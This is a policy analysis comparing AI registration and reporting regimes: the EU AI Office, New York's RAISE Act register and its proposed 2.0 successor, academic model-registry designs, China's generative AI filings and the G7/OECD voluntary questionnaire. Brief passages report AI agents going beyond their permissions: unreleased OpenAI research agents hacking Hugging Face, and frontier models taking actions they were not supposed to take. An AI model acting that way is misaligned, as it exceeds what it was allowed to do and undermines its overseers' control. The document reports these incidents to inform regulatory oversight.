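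Both rounds of questions covered much more than training compute. The AI Office can learn from a notice which companies to question, but officials hardly needed one to identify OpenAI and Anthropic. Notices would be more useful for identifying a less prominent developer, or a model not yet known outside the company.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy group, that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

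Companies that have not signed the Code will take up more of that time. Meta has not signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider outside the Code must explain how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and the Commission has warned that such providers may receive more requests for information. Every provider of a model above the threshold must file the notice, whether or not it has signed the Code.

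## New York's register of large frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of New York's General Business Law forbids a "large frontier developer" to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement only has to identify the company. The list of required information in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) includes nothing about models, training runs or compute, whereas a company that notifies the European Commission has to state how much compute a particular model took.

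Section 1428 is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the act in December 2025 and then an overhaul, Senate Bill 8828, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rest of the act requires more than registration. For example, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Registration requires none of this, so a company could file a compliant disclosure statement without having tested a model.

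### What a company files

The statement must give:

- the company's name, and every other name it does business under;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years;
- if it is publicly traded, anyone who owns at least half of it;
- a main contact to receive official inquiries, and two more in reserve.

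Few publicly traded companies have a majority owner, so most will have nobody to name. Federal securities rules already require anyone holding more than 5% of a public company to disclose the stake, which may be why the drafters asked for so little.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model passes to a new owner. Because the statement lists owners but not models, a start-up must file again if it sells 6% of its shares to a new investor, but not if it begins training a model ten times larger than its last. If a company sells a model, its renewed statement would not show which model it sold.

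Section 1428 also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new state office that runs the register. Officials might use those words to add a question about models or compute to the form. A company could object that this wording covers only details like the ones already listed, such as names and addresses. But section 1429 separately allows the office to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, which gives officials a second basis for adding the question. The federal rule proposed in 2024 had a similarly open-ended provision.

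### Which companies have to register

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer or share its owner.

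| Company | Compute for its largest model | Revenue last year | Must it register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 5 × 10^26 | $4 billion | Yes |
| Laboratory with no product yet | 5 × 10^26 | $20 million | No |
| Start-up controlled by a bank | 2 × 10^26 | $5 million, plus the bank's $30 billion | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | 4 × 10^25 | $90 billion | No |
| Software firm that refines another company's model | 10^24 of its own, on a model that took 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Probably not |

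The software firm probably escapes because the act defines a frontier developer by the compute that it has used, or intends to use, itself.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later refinement, a point that the proposed federal rule had left unclear.

The revenue test has a more serious gap. The laboratory in the second row has trained as large a model as the chatbot company and may be using it every day for its own research, but it doesn't have to register because it sells almost nothing. An earlier draft of the bill, S6953-A, would have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. At 2024 prices, the laboratory's one model would have cost about $350 million, so the draft would have covered the laboratory.

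Whether a frontier developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. One that earns $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, by which time it may have released several models.

The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it can cover a foreign company that offers its model to New Yorkers. Universities in the state are exempt for their academic research.

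### Fees and penalties

Registered companies pay fees that fund the office supervising them. The fees cover all the costs of administering the act, including handling incident reports from smaller developers that pay nothing. The sponsors' announcement on the New York State Senate's website, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents the fees as one of the act's advantages over California's law.

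The act calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify the basis for calculating them. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If officials divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a company with 40% of the group's revenue would pay $2 million. Either way, each company pays less when more of its competitors are on the list, so registered companies have a reason to point out competitors that are missing from it.

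After notice and a hearing, the office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A year without filing would bring a fine of $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. In the example above, that fine would be less than the fee, but the office can also demand the fees a company owes, so a company can't save money by not registering.

Larger penalties are probably available. If a large developer fails to submit a document the act requires, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wiley counts the disclosure statement among these documents in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On that reading, a company's first year without filing the statement could cost it $1.365 million plus fees.

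The RAISE Act doesn't expressly let anyone shut down an unregistered company's model, even though section 1428 forbids the company to operate it. The attorney general might still get a court order under an older New York statute against businesses that persistently break the law, since the act leaves existing remedies in place. The daily fine may also cause trouble because it applies to someone who operates a "large frontier model", a phrase the act doesn't define, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably see what lawmakers meant, but a company could still contest the wording.

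### Listing companies instead of models

The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the three contacts. A company on the list has in effect confirmed that it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which outsiders otherwise have to estimate. The confirmation will surprise nobody in the case of OpenAI or Google, but it would be news about a company that had kept its first large run quiet. The list provides this confirmation only once per company, because training more large models doesn't change the company's entry.

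New York registers companies, which are much easier to list than models, so its office needs nothing like the EU's rules on new versions and modified models. The list should also grow more slowly than the number of large models, because the same few developers keep training new ones. The state can publish the list without revealing much of use to a competitor or a spy.

A register of companies can also help officials with unreleased models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased research model. A public catalogue of released models would not have included it. With a register of companies, an official who knows only that OpenAI is involved can find the right person to call.

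Officials cannot tell from the register when a company starts a training run, how large the run is, or how many frontier models the company has. They also cannot check a company's compute estimate, because the company does not submit one. A developer must publish a short report whenever it releases a frontier model, so the office could compile a list of released models from company websites. Those reports must give the model's release date, the languages it handles and its intended uses, but need not state its training compute.

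The register also leaves out smaller frontier developers, although they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, just as large ones do. If a laboratory with no product had a serious incident, the office might first learn that the laboratory existed from its report. Requiring smaller developers to file only a name and telephone number would fix this.

New York lawmakers have also considered listing AI systems. *New York Assembly Bill A03356*, from January 2025, combines registration with licensing for "high-risk advanced artificial intelligence systems". Most proposals for national registries list models without requiring a licence.

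### The office and its portal

A new office for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, is responsible for the register. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with California, which gave the work to its Office of Emergency Services, and notes the New York department's reputation for aggressive enforcement of cybersecurity rules. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it is familiar with registration forms and fees, but not with training runs.

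Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, had a little over three months to prepare for the law. One person can keep a list of a dozen companies up to date, but judging their risk assessments takes a team of specialists.

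The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies had just over seven weeks to file before the 1 January deadline. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring had begun. The state may get technical help from a research centre that Governor Hochul announced on 10 November. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) says the centre's researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them.

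### Sharing reports with other states

Narayan proposed in September 2026 that New York share the confidential safety reports it receives with other states, through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan argues that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and that an accident with one of these models can do damage far from New York. Most states have no frontier AI law that would require companies to send them such reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed one.

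New York's act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it does not limit these to agencies in New York. It helps that DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, because the department would not have to build a new channel for sharing information or persuade other states to trust one.

Reports are harder to keep secret once DIGIT shares them with other states. The act exempts them from New York's public-records law, but it cannot exempt them from the laws of other states, such as Ohio or Texas. A state with broad disclosure rules might have to release a report unless its own law had a suitable exception. DIGIT could deal with this by sharing reports only with states that have such an exception, or by sending a short warning instead of the full report.

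The disclosure statements are less sensitive, and the act's exemption from public-records requests does not mention them, though it covers incident reports and internal-use summaries. A journalist might therefore be able to obtain a private company's list of 5% owners, subject to the general exceptions for privacy and trade secrets. The contacts would be useful to other states in an emergency, and sharing them would carry little risk.

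### RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill at the end of October 2026, before any company could register. They called it the RAISE Act 2.0 (Senate bill S10731). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describe its main provisions.

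| | Register under section 1428 | RAISE Act 2.0, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial test | Revenue above $500 million last year | Over $1 billion spent on developing frontier models in three years |
| Regular filing | Company details, every two years | Automated research and computing resources, every quarter |
| Urgent filing | None | Within 72 hours of a significant rise in risk or in research automation |
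| Outside checks | None | Examiners with a state licence |
| Power over compute | None | DIGIT could limit it |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day from the office | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day for later violations |

The spending test is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not released a product, but the amount required is still high. At 2024 prices, a company could have trained about 14 models at the 10^26 threshold before its chip costs alone reached $1 billion, although salaries and failed experiments might bring its total spending to that level much sooner.

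The quarterly reports would cover how much of a company's AI research is automated, including whether it uses its models to speed up the development of later ones. Unlike training compute, automation has no standard unit. A company could measure it by the share of code that models write, the share of experiments they run without supervision, or the time they save. Two companies working in the same way could report very different figures unless DIGIT told them what to count.

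The licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and the risk assessments the bill would require every 90 days. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that officials and the public now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who speak out. He said outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to information after the Hugging Face incident. Examiners would address the main weakness of every reporting duty described so far, the lack of independent checks on companies' answers.

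The bill's most far-reaching provision would let DIGIT limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research when this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. Most very large clusters are in other states, so a developer would probably argue that New York has no authority over them. The state could more easily restrict what the developer sells to New Yorkers.

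### Did registration lead to control?

New York lawmakers proposed limits on compute about two months before the duty to register took effect. They cannot have based the bill on information from the register, because the portal had not yet opened and officials had received no disclosure statements. The bill is therefore poor evidence for what critics of reporting duties often fear, which is that a government that starts by listing developers will end up telling them what to do.

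The sponsors pointed to the year's incidents. Gounardes spoke of "frightening new headlines", and Snyder said that every major frontier company had seen its models take actions they were not supposed to take. Snyder also mentioned a former Anthropic employee's widely read warning, which made the dangers of advanced AI almost an everyday topic of conversation. Similar proposals appeared in places without a register. Spangler reported that California's governor and two members of Congress had proposed "kill switch" requirements, under which developers would have to be able to shut their systems down. Hochul, who had wanted the original act narrowed, said in September that New York could also look into the idea.

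On 15 May, two months before the Hugging Face hack, the New York State Senate (2026) printed a bill by Gounardes on third-party verification of developers' compliance with the RAISE Act. Gounardes, who also sponsored the new bill, therefore already wanted at least one part of it, outside checks. The incidents more plausibly explain the new bill's timing and its boldest provision, the power over compute.

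The original act made the new bill easier to write because it had already created an office to hold the new powers, a way to charge companies for the work and a legal definition of a frontier model. Without it, lawmakers would have had to argue about each of these. The register itself helped less, because DIGIT could not set a limit on compute from a list of names and addresses. For that, it would need the figures on computing resources that the new bill would make companies report.

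In early November the bill was before the Senate Rules Committee. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. DIGIT could try to widen the register sooner, without a vote in the legislature, by adding questions about models to the disclosure form.

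## Proposals for national registries of AI models

New York registers companies, but most proposed national registries would list the models themselves. A model registry is a government database that records the same facts about every AI model above some limit. Hadfield and colleagues called for one in July 2023, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. McKernon and colleagues worked out a detailed design in September 2024. Hadfield co-wrote both, and the commentary's other two authors helped with the design, so the design is better read as a development of the commentary's proposal than as independent support for it.

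### The 2023 commentary

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues proposed setting the registration threshold just above that model. The threshold would combine capabilities with size, measured in parameters or compute, but they gave no figures. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a compute threshold slightly above that would have fallen between the later European and American thresholds. A capability threshold is harder to write into law, because there were no agreed tests for whether a new model matched GPT-4.

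Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register, and existing laws might let it begin without a vote in Congress. President Biden's order took a similar route that October, through the Commerce Department and the DPA, though it led to a survey rather than a register. (Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, so the idea came partly from someone close to one of the few firms that would have had to register.)

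The commentary claims that registration separates the "good guys", who are willing to follow a modest rule, from developers who deserve a closer look. This is only partly convincing. Filing would take little effort, so a developer with bad intentions could do it, while an honest one might fail to because it misread the threshold. Officials also can't identify unregistered developers from the registry alone. They would need another source, such as a cloud company's records, a former employee, or a customer who asked for proof of registration and didn't get it.

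The rule would be more useful once officials had found such a developer, because proving that a company offered an unregistered model is much easier than proving what the company intended to do with it. Prosecutors have similarly sometimes found it easier to convict gangsters of tax evasion than of murder.

### The 2024 design

McKernon and colleagues replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with numbers, which they offered as an example. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

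- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field or if someone has shown that it makes work in such a field easier for beginners.

The high-risk fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, hacking, and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself.

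The conditions on data and parameters cover some models that don't meet the compute condition. By the usual formula, training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 10^13 tokens of text takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would have to register it for its size alone. The last condition applies to models trained with much less compute. At 2024 prices, 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000 in chip time, which many university groups could afford. A small model could also meet this condition months after its release, if an outside researcher published a test of its hacking ability.

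| Topic | What the developer would file |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact |
| Model | Name, release date, main uses, and which parts are open to the public |
| Size | Total and active parameters, to within 10% |
| Compute | All training, including later refinement, to within 10% |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data, but not their sources |
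| Design | General type, numbers and kinds of layers, notable innovations |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters used, and the name of any cloud company |
| Security | How the developer protects the weights, data and code |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests it has already run |
| After release | What it monitors, and what would trigger a response |

McKernon and colleagues call this minimal, but it covers more than the EU's notice, which requires little more than a compute figure and the method behind it. A company would need several kinds of specialist to fill in all ten rows. Because a leak could help saboteurs, McKernon and colleagues left out the location of the hardware, which the American order had required. They also did not require developers to run any particular test.

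The longer form gives officials a simple way to check the reported compute against the parameter and token counts. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10^11 active parameters, 5 × 10^13 tokens and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Six times the product of the first two figures gives an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and later refinement can only add to that. The reported compute is too low even if all three figures are as inaccurate as the rules allow, so officials would have good reason to ask about it. The check would not catch a developer that falsified the figures consistently.

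### What happened at Volkswagen

McKernon and colleagues compare their design with registers of drugs, chemicals, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, among others. Their most instructive example is American vehicle emissions reporting, because a company cheated. Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) emissions data for that type of vehicle. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official tests and cut emissions during them. The EPA accepted the results for about six years. The cheating emerged after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

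The register had not helped anyone catch Volkswagen, but at that point its filings made the company easier to punish. Officials could see from them which models and years had the engines, and which company had vouched for the results. They based the penalties, which came to $4.3 billion, on the number of vehicles.

An AI register that relied on developers' own figures would have the same weakness. Outsiders could test a released model's abilities, so a developer that misreported them would risk being caught, but outsiders have no such test for training compute.

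### What to list, and when

A register of models needs a rule for new versions. GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI announced it, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty since. They propose letting a developer register related versions as one family and give full details only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20% in size, compute, data or a measured dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would only add its name. Because good tests of dangerous abilities did not yet exist, a version with 15% more compute and much better refinement might be far more capable and still need only a name.

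Developers would be tempted to put all their models in one family to save work. To discourage this, the strictest rule that applied to any model in a family would apply to the whole family. A list of companies, like New York's, avoids these complications.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registering autonomous agents as well as frontier models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Thousands of customers may run agents on the same model. If one of these agents emptied someone's bank account, officials could use a model registry to identify the model's developer, but not the customer running the agent. The newsletter AI Frontiers proposed agent IDs and registration for this reason in August 2026, after a workshop that Hadfield co-hosted. An agent registry would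 have an enormous number of entries, and a criminal running a downloaded model would be unlikely to apply for an ID, but banks and websites could refuse to deal with agents that had none.

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register models before public release, when they have their final figures and know which models they will release. Officials would therefore get no warning of a training run and learn nothing about models that stay inside the company. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights, and they want governments to gain a view of development in the long run. Other industries register earlier. American drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing.

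Both proposals would keep most entries secret. McKernon and colleagues would let the public look up only whether a model is registered. Secrecy makes developers more willing to accept the register, but it prevents outside researchers from correcting mistakes. Secrecy also depends on good security. In 2015 hackers stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles the files of federal employees.

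Because a fixed threshold catches more models every year, governments have a reason to raise it. But developers also need less compute over time to reach the same ability. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. A government that raised its threshold would therefore miss even more models as capable as those it originally meant to register. McKernon and colleagues propose revising the thresholds continually, which keeps them sensible but makes it harder for developers to plan and for customers to know which models must be registered.

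### When a list becomes a permit

Both proposals would restrict the use of unregistered models, so customers would need to know whether a model is registered. If the only penalty were a fine on the developer, an unregistered model could stay on sale and the register would remain a reporting duty. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. McKernon and colleagues would require users to check the register, and they consider this a more important means of enforcement than fining developers based on annual turnover. The state would need fewer inspectors if customers did much of the checking. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting ordinary chatbot users, but a phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products could face a substantial fine.

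They point to similar duties on banks, which must verify their customers' identities, on pharmacies, which must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner, and on employers, which must check that staff may work in the country. But pharmacies and employers are checking that the government has already approved the doctor or the worker. Their duties are an awkward precedent for a register with no licensing or required standards.

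The ban on unregistered models would cause almost no delay if a website issued a registration number as soon as a developer submitted the form, but it could cause a long delay if an official had to accept the form first. The 2024 design asks for a description of the model's architecture that lets an expert tell it apart from similar models. An official could keep sending that description back for more detail while the model stayed off the market.

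Hadfield and colleagues would also let officials remove a model from the register, which they treat as the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Because using an unregistered model would be banned, removal would cut off all of the model's customers, even if the developer's only fault was inadequate disclosure. Lawmakers could limit officials' discretion by having the register issue numbers automatically and by leaving removals to a court.

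Critics of registries often object that they are a first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing among the measures it could support, along with compulsory off switches, limits on access to powerful models and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Hadfield and colleagues had already described registration as a foundation for licensing where policymakers saw a need for it. In 2026 Hadfield argued more generally that law has to provide ways of making and applying rules, as well as the rules themselves.

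So the critics describe the authors' hopes fairly accurately. The authors' best reply is that officials who know more about the models can write narrower rules, and may find that some models need no rules at all. That should matter to people who fear clumsy licensing, but not to those who oppose licensing altogether.

### China's filing system

China already requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. Companies had completed 1,245 of these filings by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

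China's registration system has no compute threshold. It covers services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", terms that the rules do not define. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the system applies to all AI services open to the public, including those developed abroad. The 2023 measures behind it also require a security assessment before release (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

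A company first files its business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, product details and its own security assessment. For a large model, it also files the service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The regulator's local office then consults the company and tests the model, sometimes repeatedly, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. It must report later changes within ten working days.

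A company that launches without a filing number risks fines and removal of its service, and in extreme cases those responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores also refuse to list an app without a number. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler registration with the local office. Every app in use must display the name and number of its model so that customers can check it quickly, much as the American proposals intended.

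Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give earlier totals, which show how quickly the lists have grown.

| Total by the end of | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

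These figures count services, and one model can need several filings. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The review is hard to evaluate because the regulator publishes completed filings but not refusals, so outsiders don't know how often the review stops a service or makes a company change one. Pi and colleagues also doubt that officials can verify everything companies submit. Enforcement is active. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules. Some of these may have been filed services with illegal content, so the figure doesn't show how many companies avoid filing.

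The public learns a little from a separate, older register of algorithms, which the regulator publishes as a series of Word documents. Pi and colleagues compiled these and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Three-quarters of the organisations had registered only one. The totals give a rough picture of the industry, though they may be somewhat inflated because local governments reward registration. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to a million yuan per algorithm.

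The individual entries are much less informative. DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous, but nothing in its entry suggested that it deserved particular attention. A register with a compute threshold might not have listed it at all. DeepSeek reported that the base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both the European and the American thresholds.

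*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that China's measures also don't cover internal research and use. They apply to services offered to the public, so a company could train a model of any size for its own researchers without filing it.

The growth of the Chinese system gives critics of registries some support. It started with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and later added synthetic images and voices, chatbots, and rules on labelling AI-generated content. A draft rule on AI companions, published in December 2025, also called for registration. It took effect in July 2026, and the regulator's next autumn batch included an AI companion service. Pi and colleagues describe the register as reusable scaffolding, to which officials can add duties without creating a new system each time.

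China is weaker evidence that a registration requirement turns into a licensing requirement. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a condition of entering the market from the start, although McKernon and colleagues described the original duty as a filing within ten days of publication, which sounds like notice after the fact. Chinese officials also wanted to control the content that AI services provide to the public, an aim absent from both American proposals.

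### Open models and stale entries

A ban on using unregistered models would affect open models most, because anyone can download their weights. If a developer abroad had no reason to register, every company that used its model would be breaking the law. The 2024 design also requires a legal entity, which volunteers who build a model together might not have. A government could reduce these problems by letting a large user or a hosting site register the model on the developer's behalf. Either could count the parameters in the published weights, but would have to rely on what the developer said about the training compute and data.

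McKernon and colleagues expect open models to face stricter rules in future, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released and users can cheaply remove the safeguards. They also note that openness lets outsiders study models for flaws and limits how much power a few companies gain over the technology. Their register would only record which parts of a model are open, which would be useful to people on either side of the debate over openness. The harm would come from the ban on use, and a government could create the register without that ban.

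Registers also go out of date. The United Kingdom publishes records of the algorithms that public bodies use, and Pi and colleagues examined one for a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse. According to the 2022 entry, an impact assessment would be done before the police began using the tool. By 2025 the entry had no assessment and no update, and the fact that the police had put the tool on hold could be found only in other sources. British officials decide which changes are important enough to report, and they face no fixed deadline and no penalty for failing to report them.

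McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They argue that quarterly updates would add work without much new information and that yearly updates would leave entries out of date. China's ten-day limit is stricter and carries penalties. A deadline prompts companies to review their entries, but a busy company can confirm an old entry without reading it. The UK's record was at least public, so outsiders could notice what was missing, whereas officials would have to find such gaps themselves in a secret register.

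## Voluntary reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has set up a voluntary reporting system with no compute threshold and no fines. Since 2025, it has invited organisations of every size to describe publicly how they manage AI risks.

### The code and the questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at a summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes a code of 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it.

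In March 2024 the G7 decided to monitor how organisations applied the code. It gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. After a pilot that summer, the OECD opened a questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections.

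| Section | Questions | Examples of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks and red-teams its systems |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects model weights, personal data and copyright |
| Transparency | 5 | Whether it publishes test results and the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it builds risk management into its governance, and whether it keeps records of incidents |
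| Content authentication | 2 | Whether users can tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Safety research | 4 | What research it does or pays for |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports AI education or the UN's development goals |

Any organisation that develops or deploys "advanced AI systems" may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The term excludes almost no AI systems, because the OECD's definition covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or content. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, has reported twice.

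The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question at least once every 12 months and attest that the answers are accurate. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left nothing blank and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. The heaviest sanction is removal from the OECD's web page of participants, which the OECD can impose for reporting late, ignoring follow-up requests, giving inaccurate information or acting out of line with the organisation's own report.

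### Two rounds of reports

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 30 November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |

The number of French participants rose from none to ten in the year that France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of a revised questionnaire. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Japan, where the process began, had the most reports in the first round. Encouragement from a host government probably explains these numbers better than the amount of advanced AI in each country does.

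OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, it appears, Google reported in both years. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in 2026. Meta, xAI and France's Mistral have never reported. No Chinese developer has reported either, and China does not appear to meet any of the conditions for taking part. Mandatory reporting above a compute threshold would have covered Meta and xAI, but it would have left out most of the organisations that did report, which have probably never trained a model with even 1% of 10^26 operations.

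Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not done so again by the end of November 2026, including Amazon and the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank. Both were by then overdue under the 12-month rule. The OECD (2026) announced in May that more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so. Mistral had also pledged but not yet reported.

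### What the answers contain

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. According to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the larger technology firms used more advanced methods to evaluate risk, and organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

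These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves. The OECD did not visit the organisations or test their models, so "more advanced" may partly reflect how well an organisation described its practices.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the study's writers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The researchers found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with accounts of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, meaning users of AI that someone else may have built, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. Their appendix shows that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with Microsoft's the longest.

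They also found the answers difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described red-team tests but rarely gave an error rate or a score. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. For example, a company could answer a privacy question by confirming that it had a privacy policy.

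A year before the questionnaire opened, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) had compared the code with other government policies on transparency and found that they were generally vague. For example, they did not specify how precisely developers should report numbers.

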